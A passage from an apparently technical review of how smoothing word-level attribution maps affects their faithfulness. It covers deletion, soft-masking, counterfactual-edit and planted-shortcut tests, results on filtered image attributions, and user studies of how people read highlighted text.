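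More generally, removing tokens produces text unlike anything in the model's training data. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) give the example of "The beautiful images and solemn words", which a classifier rates 99.1% positive. They replaced the tokens with an unknown-word token, starting with those that integrated gradients scored highest. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the rating to 71.7%, but masking "The" and "and" as well raised it to 94.8%. The prediction never flipped, so a test that counts how many tokens one must mask to change the label would give this explanation the worst possible score, although its first three choices were reasonable.

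How often this happens depends on the model. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa classifiers were almost equally accurate, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7. But masking words never changed BERT's prediction for 9% of comments, compared with 86% for RoBERTa. Most of the comments were inoffensive, and deleting words from an inoffensive comment rarely makes it toxic. Crothers and colleagues conclude that such tests can compare explanations of one model but not the interpretability of different models. They can therefore be used to compare raw and smoothed maps of the same model. With this RoBERTa model, however, a test that only checks whether the label flips would give both maps the same score on most comments, so the change in probability is more informative.

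### Soft masking

Zhao and Aletras propose soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which remove part of each token's embedding instead of whole tokens. For sufficiency, they keep each number in the embedding with a probability equal to the token's attribution score. In a model with 768 numbers per token, a score of 0.25 keeps about 192 of them. For comprehensiveness, they remove each number with that probability, so a score of 0.25 removes about a quarter of the embedding.

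Soft masking is useful for studying smoothing because it uses the scores themselves, so lowering a spike from 1.00 to 0.40 changes the result even when the ranking stays the same. However, the scores must lie between 0 and 1, so anyone testing a signed map must first decide how to handle negative scores. If they take absolute values, for example, the test no longer checks the signs.

To judge the tests themselves, Zhao and Aletras counted how often each one preferred a real attribution to random scores. They used five attribution methods and four text datasets:

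| Test | Whole tokens | Soft masking |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Soft masking did better, but random choice would score 0.5. The low figures for whole tokens may partly reflect ties, because the measure counts a tie as a failure and the maximum in the formulas can produce many zeros. Even so, 0.529 is weak for a test meant to separate informative scores from random ones. A small difference between a raw and a smoothed map on any of these tests is therefore not strong evidence.

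### Flat scores and the share of words kept

Soft masking can also favour flat maps, because the average score determines how much of the text survives. Huang and Chan analyse a version that keeps or removes whole tokens at random. For a text of $n$ tokens with scores $s_i$ between 0 and 1, the expected share kept is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

When a map has higher scores, the sufficiency test keeps more words and the comprehensiveness test removes more. Both results can improve even if the map is no better at identifying the important words.

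On film reviews with a Llama model, random attributions scored 0.132 on the original soft sufficiency test, while four gradient-based methods scored between 0.086 and 0.089. The test kept about 80 words per review with the random attributions and 18 to 21 with the gradient-based methods.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each map keeps the same expected share $\pi$:

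$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and summarise the results by the area under the curve.

With mirrored edges, smoothing leaves the average score unchanged. The distortion comes in when someone rescales the smoothed map to make its colours strong again. Take ten tokens, one near the middle with a score of 0.90 and nine with 0.10. Smooth the scores with a kernel of width 5, then multiply them all so that the highest is 0.90 again:

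| Map | Tokens kept on average | Chance of keeping the decisive token | Chance when every map keeps 1.8 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.8 | 90% | 90% |
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 1$ | 3.8 | 90% | 79% |
| Box | 6.2 | 90% | 36% |

Without the correction, the box-filtered map is as likely as the raw map to keep the decisive token, and it also keeps more than four other words, so it would probably do better on sufficiency. With the correction, the chance of keeping the decisive token falls to 36%, which exposes the dilution. The Gaussian-filtered map loses much less because raising scores to a power sharpens a peak that is still in the right place. The correction doesn't completely remove the effect of rescaling, since the box-filtered map would have only a 26% chance if it had never been rescaled.

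In Huang and Chan's corrected sufficiency test, random scores had the lowest average for both language models, as expected of a sound test. The corrected comprehensiveness test was less convincing, since random scores beat three of the eight attribution methods with one model and two with the other. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half the words. When it kept only a small share, where a single decisive token should matter most, the test could hardly distinguish real attributions from random ones. The test can correct an unfair comparison between flat and spiky maps, but it may still miss the loss of one important word.

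### Edits that keep the text natural

Another approach replaces important words instead of deleting them. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, train a language model as an editor. They mask the top 10% of tokens according to an attribution method and have the editor fill the gaps to change the classifier's prediction. If that fails, they mask another 10%, up to 50%. They count the method that needs the fewest edits as the most faithful.

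The edited texts are much more typical of what the model predicts than masked ones. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh called a text unnatural if it was less likely under the model than 99% of the original sentences. For an instruction-tuned Gemma model and one gradient method, 97.5% of the texts were unnatural when an unknown-word token replaced the important words, and 19.9% when the words were deleted. With three editors, the figures were 1.4%, 2.6% and 8.3%. Hardly any of the altered texts were unnatural under a version of Gemma fine-tuned for the task, so the choice of replacement matters most for general-purpose models.

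With the fine-tuned model and one of the editors, changing the prediction on short film reviews required editing 33.5% of the tokens when they were chosen by gradient norm and 44.6% when they were chosen at random. Integrated gradients required 45.7%, but used only five steps. With the instruction-tuned model on news topics, no method consistently beat random choice.

The editor is also the weak point of this test. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that it may flip the label by exploiting shortcuts in the classifier. It can also make a misleading smoothed map pass. Suppose that a model judges "The food was good" by "good" alone, and that smoothing puts "was" at the top of the map. The editor can change "was" to "wasn't" and flip the prediction, so the map passes even though the model ignored "was". The test finds places where a new word could change the prediction, but the model may not have used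 the original words there to make it. A fixed substitution limits what the editor can change. For instance, changing "3 / 10" to "8 / 10" tests one number and leaves the rest of the review alone.

### Planted shortcuts

All these tests lack a known answer to compare with. Bastings and colleagues create one by training a model to use a shortcut that they have planted. They take ordinary texts, insert made-up words that appear nowhere else in the data, and let these words decide the label. The planted examples make the dataset 20% larger. There are three kinds of rule:

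- **Single token:** one made-up word gives the label.
- **Token in context:** the word gives the label only if another made-up word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two made-up words are present, and their order gives the label.

For the two-word rules, they also put one of the words into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the models could not rely on either word alone. To check that the models had learned the rules, they tested them on texts with planted words. Accuracy was at least 99.7%, compared with 50% (chance) for models trained on the original data.

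Bastings and colleagues score each attribution method by precision, the share of the planted words among its top $k$ tokens, where $k$ is the number of planted words. They also report how far down the ranking one must go to find all of them. These were some of the precision scores for BERT on film reviews from IMDb:

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
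| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The best method depends on the model. For an LSTM, an older kind of network, gradient times input found every single planted word, while the gradient norm found only about half the words in most two-word tests. Methods that worked on single words did not always work on pairs.

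They did not test smoothed maps, but the kernel's effect can be calculated for a map that is empty except for one planted word. A width-5 box produces a five-way tie for first place. Breaking the tie at random lowers the expected precision from 1 to 0.2 and moves the planted word's average rank from 1 to 3. The Gaussian keeps the word in first place.

Even the Gaussian can misrank words when two are planted. If they are far apart and score 1.00 and 0.50, smoothing lowers them to 0.40 and 0.20. The immediate neighbours of the stronger word get 0.24 each, so both outrank the weaker planted word, which drops from second place to fourth. Precision falls from 1 to 0.5. This happens whenever the weaker word scores less than about 61% of the stronger one. A test that plants only one word at a time would miss it.

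Made-up words are easier to find than most real shortcuts because they have no other meaning and always determine the label. Ebert and colleagues grouped texts by their highest-scored words and looked for a group that matched a known shortcut. With a planted two-word rule, one group contained every planted example and nothing else. With real ratings such as "3 / 10", the best group was 98% pure but contained only half of the reviews with ratings. In most of the reviews it missed, at most one digit was among the five highest-scored words.

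The planted answer also shows which words matter, but not how large their scores should be or whether two effects should cancel. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

### Gaussian filtering of image attributions

The best direct evidence on filtered attributions comes from image classifiers. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) applied Gaussian filters to integrated gradients and gradient times input attributions for VGG11 and ResNet18. The kernels were up to 257 pixels wide, with $\sigma$ equal to a quarter of the width.

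They arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2×2 grid and asked for an explanation of one class at a time. The localization score is the share of all positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph:

$$L = \frac{\text{positive attribution on the correct photograph}}{\text{positive attribution on the whole grid}}$$

An even spread scores 0.25 and a perfect map scores 1. This is an imperfect test of faithfulness, because the other photographs can also affect the output. If two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, the model may use features of one as evidence for the other.

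In a stricter version called DiFull, Rao and colleagues pass each photograph through the network separately and give it its own output. The other three photographs cannot affect that output, so any credit they receive must be wrong. Two opposite corners contain photographs of the same class, which exposes methods that highlight every object of that class whether or not the output depends on it.

On ordinary grids, the unfiltered maps put positive credit on the wrong photographs almost as readily as on the right one. Filtering greatly reduced this error on VGG11, and wider kernels reduced it further. With a kernel width of 257, filtered integrated gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM, a popular method that builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer.

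Cancellation probably explains much of the gain. Suppose the correct photograph has positive scores adding up to 6 and negative scores adding up to −3, while each of the other three has 5 and −5.5. The localization score is $6/21$, or 0.29. Averaging all the scores within each photograph leaves the correct one with a net total of 3 and the others with −0.5 each, so the localization score rises to 1. The filtered map is right about each photograph as a whole, but it no longer shows that all four contained strong evidence both for and against the class. Rao and colleagues' example maps fit this account, since wide filters separated the positive and negative regions cleanly.

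On DiFull, filtering lowered the scores of gradient methods slightly because it moved some credit across the borders between photographs. Without filtering, these methods were almost perfect, since the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero. The size of the drop depends on the kernel's width relative to the photograph's, which was 224 pixels. If positive credit were spread evenly over the connected photograph, a kernel of width 129 would move about a tenth of it onto the others, and a kernel of width 257 about a fifth. This leak is far worse in text because a decisive token is only one position wide. Even the width-5 Gaussian moves 60% of the token's credit to its neighbors.

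Rao and colleagues also checked whether filtered maps did well and badly on the same images as Grad-CAM. The table gives the rank correlation between the two methods' localization scores:

| Kernel width | Integrated gradients, VGG11 | Integrated gradients, ResNet18 | Input times gradient, VGG11 | Input times gradient, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
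| 17 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 33 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 65 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 129 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 257 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

For integrated gradients on VGG11, the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.80 at width 129, then fell to 0.71 at width 257 while localization was still improving, so no single width was best on both measures. The correlation compares one summary number per explanation, so it does not show that the maps agree pixel by pixel. Agreement with Grad-CAM also does not prove faithfulness, because in DiFull, Grad-CAM assigned attribution to both photographs of the repeated class when only one could affect the output.

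Filtering input times gradient on ResNet18 barely helped. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalization, which shifts a layer's inputs so that they centre on zero. A contribution is an input multiplied by a weight, so if centring makes the input's sign more or less random, the contribution's sign becomes more or less random too. Averaging such contributions would mostly cancel them out. The information about whether a feature counts for or against the class would then be in the network's bias terms, which input times gradient leaves out.

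To test this, they added batch normalization to VGG11, and filtering input times gradient no longer helped there either. This is good evidence that batch normalization is responsible, though it does not confirm the explanation about signs. Filtering still helped integrated gradients on ResNet18, possibly because those scores are complete and so include changes that input times gradient assigns to the biases.

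Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found similar results with larger networks. On VGG19, filtering raised the correlation between integrated gradients and Grad-CAM from 0.3 to 0.78. They describe DiFull as a coarse check that is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because it cannot show whether the credit within the connected photograph is in the right place. For example, a map that spread one decisive pixel's credit over the middle of the photograph would get a perfect score.

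Their explanation for why filtering works also fits text poorly. In the networks they tested, the input-times-gradient contributions add up to the output, apart from the biases. If each part of the network looks at only a small region, the sum of the contributions in that region gives its local effect. A language model's attention can connect distant tokens directly, so the sum over a window of neighbouring tokens may not give a local effect.

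### A proposed test for text

No published study appears to have measured how filter width affects the faithfulness of smoothed token scores on text. The design below is a proposed test, and nobody has yet shown that it works.

It would use one model and one attribution method, and smooth each raw map with box and Gaussian kernels of widths 3, 5, 9 and 17. The cases would combine planted rules with changes to real texts:

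| Case | Rule or change | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Single planted word | One made-up word gives the label | Dilution and leaked credit |
| Distant planted pair | Two made-up words give the label together | Whether the weaker spike survives |
| Planted negation | One made-up word makes the label negative unless another comes directly before it | Cancellation |
| Planted phrase | Five made-up words give the label only as a phrase | Whether smoothing helps with a real block |
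| Rating in a review | Change "3 / 10" to "8 / 10" | Reliance on a number |
| Name or identity word | Replace it with another name or a neutral word | Reliance on the word or on its neighbours |

The planted phrase makes the test fair to smoothing, because a test with only isolated words would favour the raw map. As in Bastings and colleagues' experiments, the researchers would first have to confirm that the model had learned each rule, and they should repeat the training several times.

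For planted cases, the researchers would mainly report precision, the rank of the last planted word, and the share of absolute credit on words outside the rule. For real texts, they would mask single words and whole phrases, then compare the signed change in output with the change implied by the scores. They should report the word and phrase results separately, since a map can be faithful for phrases but not for words. If the test includes soft masking, every map should keep the same expected share of words.

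When the attribution method uses random samples, tests should also compare the smoothed map with a raw map computed from more samples. Otherwise, an improvement from smoothing might only show that the original map used too few samples.

### Publishing the kernel and the residual

A second part of the proposal concerns tools that already smooth their maps. They could publish the kernel and the residual, which is what smoothing removed from each score:

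$$r_i = \phi_i - \tilde{\phi}_i$$

The residual is the raw map minus the smoothed map, so adding it to the smoothed map restores the raw map exactly. The description of the smoothing should include the kernel's weights and width, how the tool treated the edges, and whether it took absolute values before smoothing or rescaled the scores afterwards.

For a lone score of 1.00 and a width-5 box, the residual is 0.80 at the decisive token and −0.20 at each of its four neighbours. In "The chef never disappoints anyone", the residual is 0.50 for "never" and −0.50 for "disappoints", which is everything the smoothed map lost about those two words. In the restaurant review with the width-3 box, the three largest residuals by magnitude are 0.39 for "not", −0.36 for "bad" and −0.29 for "slow".

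Readers could use a single number to tell when smoothing has changed a map a lot, such as the sum of the absolute residuals divided by the sum of the absolute raw scores. With a width-5 box filter, this ratio is 1.6 for a lone spike and 0.48 for a run of five equal scores. The ratio is lower for the run because the filter changes only the area around its edges.

A large residual can come from sampling error as well as from a token that matters. The tool can check by masking that token alone and running the model once more. If the output changes by about as much as the raw score implies, smoothing has hidden a real effect, and the tool should flag the token in its display.

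## How people read highlighted text

Whether smoothing an attribution map helps depends on what people take from the map. To measure this, researchers can ask people which map they prefer, time how long they take to use each one, or check whether they can predict what the model will do. A more basic test is whether people read the displayed scores correctly, for instance by rating a dark word as more important than a pale one.

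These measures can disagree. People may prefer a map that misleads them, and the crowd workers in Jain and colleagues' study found even random spans easy to read. People can also do well at their own task without understanding the model, which limits what Zafar and colleagues' labelling experiment can show. A map that only looks convincing is least likely to score well when people have to predict the model's behaviour from it.

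### Ratings that depart from the colours

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read word highlighting correctly. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from English reviews, with each word shaded in red. They presented the shading as the explanation of a sentiment model but chose the shades at random, so a word's colour had nothing to do with its meaning or length. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

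If the workers had simply read off the colour, nothing else about the word should have mattered. Schuff and colleagues fitted a regression that allows curved effects and gives each worker a separate baseline and a separate response to colour. Five other factors had significant effects:

- **Word length:** ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. Longer words have a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise.
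- **Sentence length:** words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- **Order:** ratings rose over the course of the 150 sentences.
- **Sentiment:** strongly positive and strongly negative words got higher ratings, as if workers were partly rating what mattered to them.
- **Rank:** a word got a lower rating when more of the other words in its sentence were darker, even if its own colour was the same.

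Colour still mattered far more than the other five factors. Its F statistic was 729, while none of the others exceeded 4.5. An F statistic isn't an effect size, but colour also had by far the widest range in the fitted curves. So people mostly read the map correctly, with smaller distortions from the other factors.

In a second study, 25 people gave 3,750 ratings in a fact-checking task with German sentences. The study confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and order, but not of rank. It also found effects of capitalisation, grammatical role and position in the sentence. In the regression, writing a word entirely in capitals raised its rating by about one point on the seven-point scale, although this estimate was imprecise, and capitalising the first letter raised it by about a quarter of a point.

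The third study replaced the random shades with integrated gradients from a real sentiment model. Sixty people gave 9,000 ratings, a third of them for ordinary highlighting. Word length and rank again affected the ratings, but sentence length, order and sentiment did not. Word length was the only factor that distorted ratings in all three studies.

Nobody in these studies saw a smoothed map, but two findings are relevant to smoothing. If readers judge a word's colour relative to the rest of the sentence, a filter can change how they read the word by changing only the colours of its neighbours. Readers also tended to treat very pale colours as no colour. One worker gave a pale surname the lowest rating and commented that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name". A filter that makes a decisive word paler, as in the earlier "Eastwood" example, could lead readers to make the same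 mistake.

### Correcting the display

In the third study, Schuff and colleagues tested ordinary highlighting and two ways to counter the distortions. Each person saw 50 sentences in each format.

For one format, the researchers corrected the colours using the regression from the first study, which predicted how important each word would seem compared with the same colour in a reference context. They darkened words that the regression predicted people would underrate and lightened those it predicted they would overrate. Since a word's rank depends on the colours of all the others, they adjusted the words one at a time and went through the sentence repeatedly.

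The other format replaced the shading with a bar for each word. All bars have the same width, so a long word gets no more colour than a short one, and the drawing area gives readers a fixed zero and maximum.

| Distortion | Corrected colours | Bars |
|---|---|---|
| Word length | Replaced by a different distortion | Removed |
| Order | Removed | Still present, with high ratings at first |
| Rank | Not removed | Not removed |

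Neither bars nor corrected colours removed most of the other distortions. Bars did not remove the rank effect, even though Schuff and colleagues expected a fixed scale to stop people from comparing words with one another. Compared with ordinary highlighting, bars also lowered ratings overall by roughly 0.4 points, while corrected colours raised them by roughly 0.7.

Correcting the colours also stops them from showing the scores themselves, so a reader who carefully compares two shades will get the wrong answer. Bars avoid this problem and are the better-supported choice for a tool that shows word-level scores. They also deal with word length without mixing scores, which a convolution filter cannot do.

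### The pull of neighbouring words

Applying a filter means assuming that neighbouring scores belong together. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested whether readers treat them that way. It used the same rating task with 150 sentences from English Wikipedia and described the model as a fact checker. In one experiment, 64 people saw random scores; in another, 36 people saw SHAP scores from a real language model.

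The researchers separated neighbouring words that form a phrase with the rated word from those that don't. Two words counted as a phrase if they shared the smallest possible unit in the sentence's grammatical tree and occurred together unusually often in Wikipedia, as "ice" and "hockey" do. The regression controlled for the rated word's own colour and for the factors from the earlier studies.

The shading of neighbouring words affected how important a word seemed in two opposite ways. With assimilation, a word seemed more important beside a dark neighbour and less important beside a pale one. With the contrast effect, a dark neighbour made the word seem less important.

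| Neighbour | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | Assimilation, for words of medium colour (p = 0.04) | No significant effect |
| Right, same phrase | No significant effect | Assimilation for pale words, contrast for medium ones (p = 0.01) |
| Left, unrelated | Contrast (p = 0.002) | No significant effect |
| Right, unrelated | Contrast (p = 0.049) | No significant effect |

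Both experiments suggest that a word's neighbours and the phrase it belongs to affect its rating. The left neighbour in a phrase influenced the rating when the scores were random, but the right one did when they were SHAP scores. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this difference arises because SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other, whereas random scores do not.

Some of these results are fragile. With four tests per experiment, a strict correction for multiple testing would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and the assimilation found with random scores would no longer be significant. Its p-value also rose to 0.08 when the researchers used another measure of how often words occur together. The contrast effect of an unrelated left neighbour is the most secure finding in the experiment with random scores.

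The effects were also modest. With random scores, the fitted effect of a left neighbour in the same phrase spans about one unit on the regression's underlying scale. In Schuff and colleagues' English study, one rating point corresponded to about two such units. If the scales are comparable, the left neighbour changed a rating by at most half a point. The effect spans about 2.5 units in the SHAP experiment, but that experiment had fewer participants.

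The two experiments also tested again for the distortions found earlier. Word length and order still mattered in both, and sentence length had no effect in either. Jacovi and colleagues report that capitalisation also mattered in both, but their statistics for the SHAP experiment show no significant effect (p = 0.71).

### Averaging twice, or the wrong unit

One of two interpretations of assimilation is that readers already average the scores within a phrase, so a filter would average them a second time. Suppose "ice" scores 0.20, "hockey" scores 0.60 and the words around them score zero. A reader who shifts the score of "hockey" a quarter of the way towards that of "ice" sees it as 0.50. A triangular filter of width 3 changes the displayed scores to 0.25 for "ice" and 0.35 for "hockey". The same reader then sees "hockey" as about 0.33, little more than half its raw score.

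This argument applies only within phrases. When two adjacent words were unrelated, readers in the random-score experiment exaggerated the difference between them. A filter would counteract this, but not necessarily by the right amount, and a kernel of fixed width smooths phrases and unrelated words in the same way.

The other interpretation is that single words are the wrong unit to display. People may read "New York" as one unit, in which case few would want separate scores for "New" and "York". Jacovi and colleagues lean towards this view and question whether tools should continue to show scores word by word. This is a reason to score whole phrases instead of filtering, because each score then describes something the reader already treats as a unit. Giving both words the same colour also leaves no difference for the reader to average.

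However, the ratings don't show that phrase scores would work better, since nobody saw any. The maps also showed only the strength of each score, in a single colour, so the ratings can't show how people combine scores with opposite signs, such as those of "not" and "bad". Researchers could test the two interpretations by showing people the same scores as raw words, filtered words and phrases, then asking how removing a particular word or phrase would affect the output.

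### Letting people choose the segments

If the right unit of text to score depends on the reader's question, a tool can let the reader choose it. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents such a tool. Users start with words, sentences or paragraphs and then mark any stretch of text they want to score separately. The tool removes different combinations of segments, collects ten answers from the language model for each altered text, and estimates a Shapley value for each segment from the share of answers that meet a chosen condition, such as containing "no".

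In one worked example, a restaurant serves only steak tartare, and GPT-4o-mini has to decide whether to recommend it to a customer who doesn't eat raw meat. The model correctly advises against it. Sentence scores identify the right two sentences, but they don't show whether the model used the fact that tartare was the only dish. The user therefore separates out phrases such as "signature and only dish" and scores the text again. The new phrases get high scores, which no filter could have produced from the sentence scores.

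CafGa also reports a fidelity score, which measures how quickly the answer changes as the tool removes the highest-scored segments. In the example, the score rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Part of that rise may come from using smaller segments, which also had an advantage in Zafar and colleagues' deletion test.

Boyle and colleagues tested the tool in two stages. In the first, ten people used it to create explanations for tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering. Six of them had machine-learning experience. The four novices found the tool harder to use, rating its ease of use 3.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.0 for the others. But they rated it slightly higher for helping them understand the model, at 6.3 compared with 5.8.

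Four other people, all with machine-learning training, then each compared ten sets of three explanations and chose the most helpful in each set. They chose the explanation made with CafGa 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%, whereas random choice would give each a third.

The study measured the preferences of only four judges. A person who picks segments by hand is likely to choose phrases that other people would also consider relevant, so the result is plausible whether or not it is faithful to the model. The judges did not have to predict the model's answer to a changed text. The study therefore suggests that people like flexible segments, but it does not show that the segments help them understand the model better.

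In a larger preference study, Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company about explanations of news summaries. They showed no significant preference between maps that scored only whole sentences and maps that also split some sentences into smaller parts. Finer detail in the most important places may still help people find the decisive words, but checking this would require a different test.

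### Different tasks need different explanations

Preference studies also leave out what the reader wants to do with the map. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave people specific tasks and counted correct answers. Participants worked with a few numerical traits, such as "glow", rather than text. The traits described imaginary alien patients, whom participants had to treat without being able to use medical knowledge. An "alien researcher" supplied a weight for each trait, which served as the attribution.

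The researchers optimised some sets of these weights to be as faithful as possible. They optimised others to be sparse (many weights set to zero), robust (similar patients got similar explanations), or both. They first used small decision trees as simulated users to predict which would work best. Real participants then studied ten examples and answered 30 questions.

| Task | Best in the simulation | Result for all participants |
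|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a doctor used a forbidden trait | Faithful | Faithful beat all three others |
| Decide whether a risk score went up or down after one change | Robust | Robust clearly beat only sparse |
| Predict whether a patient is healthy | Faithful and sparse | Faithful clearly beat only sparse and robust combined |
| The same, under time pressure | Sparse | No significant differences |

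The first row is the most relevant to smoothing. It corresponds to an audit, in which someone checks whether a model used a feature it should have ignored. The forbidden trait often had a small effect, which faithful explanations showed but sparse ones could round down to zero. Participants tended to learn a simple rule that any nonzero weight meant the doctor had used the trait. This rule would fail on a smoothed text map, because smoothing can give nonzero scores to words the model ignored.

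The result for the second task is harder to interpret. Robust explanations described the general trend of the risk score and left out small local ups and downs, which should help with what-if questions. But many of the successful participants in that group did not use the explanations. They worked out rules from the ten examples instead, perhaps because the explanations hardly changed from one patient to the next. Even a clear benefit would be evidence for smoothing by input perturbation, not for filtering along the text.

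The groups were small, with a median of 10 people. Of the 17 differences that the simulation predicted, only 7 were significant among all participants. Thirteen were significant among the better half of each group, but that half had about five people. The researchers also favoured test questions on which they expected the best explanation to make a difference. The audit result is the strongest because it held among all participants.

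Almost half of the 287 recruits failed the comprehension checks, which tested basics such as whether a larger number means a bigger effect. Some may have been careless, but even a short list of attributions seems to need explanation.

The time limit in the last task tested accuracy under pressure, not speed. Schuff and colleagues recorded how long each rating took, but they used the times to discard very slow responses, not to compare the displays. It is therefore still unknown whether any kind of smoothing helps people read a map faster.

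### Predicting an image classifier

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on images with 1,150 people, but the researchers never measured smoothness. The study therefore does not quite support the claim that Tadesse and colleagues cite it for, which is that people detect model biases better with smooth explanations than with faithful ones.

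The researchers measured how accurately participants could predict a classifier's answers. Participants saw five images at a time, each with the classifier's answer and an attribution map, and then guessed its answers for seven new images without maps. Maps on the new images could have given away the answers without teaching participants how the classifier works. After three such rounds, the researchers compared each group's accuracy with that of people who had seen no maps.

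There were three pairs of classes. One classifier told huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves into two plant families, and the third often confused two kinds of fox. In the table, 1.00 means no improvement over seeing no maps:

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
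| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, occlusion (which covers parts of the image) and SmoothGrad significantly improved people's predictions of the classifier's answers. In the last round, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84% of the answers, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. On leaves, plain gradients did as well as SmoothGrad. No method helped significantly with the foxes, possibly because knowing where to look helps little when the two classes look alike there.

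The comparison between plain gradients and SmoothGrad comes closest to isolating the effect of smoothing, and SmoothGrad scored clearly higher for only one pair of classes. Colin and colleagues also estimated each map's complexity from how well it compressed as an image file. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but results for leaves were inconclusive. Smooth maps often compress well, so this is indirect evidence that smoothness helps on one task.

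Faithfulness, as measured by a deletion test, did not predict which maps helped people. This is a reason not to choose a method by that score alone. It does not show that people do better with unfaithful maps, because deletion tests have flaws and the comparison covered only six methods.

The husky classifier's bias was also unusually easy to see on a coarse map. Snow can fill much of a photograph, so a blurred patch of colour is enough to show that the classifier relied on the background. But a text classifier's bias can depend on a single word, as in the earlier toxicity classifier example, and a blurred patch may not show which word.
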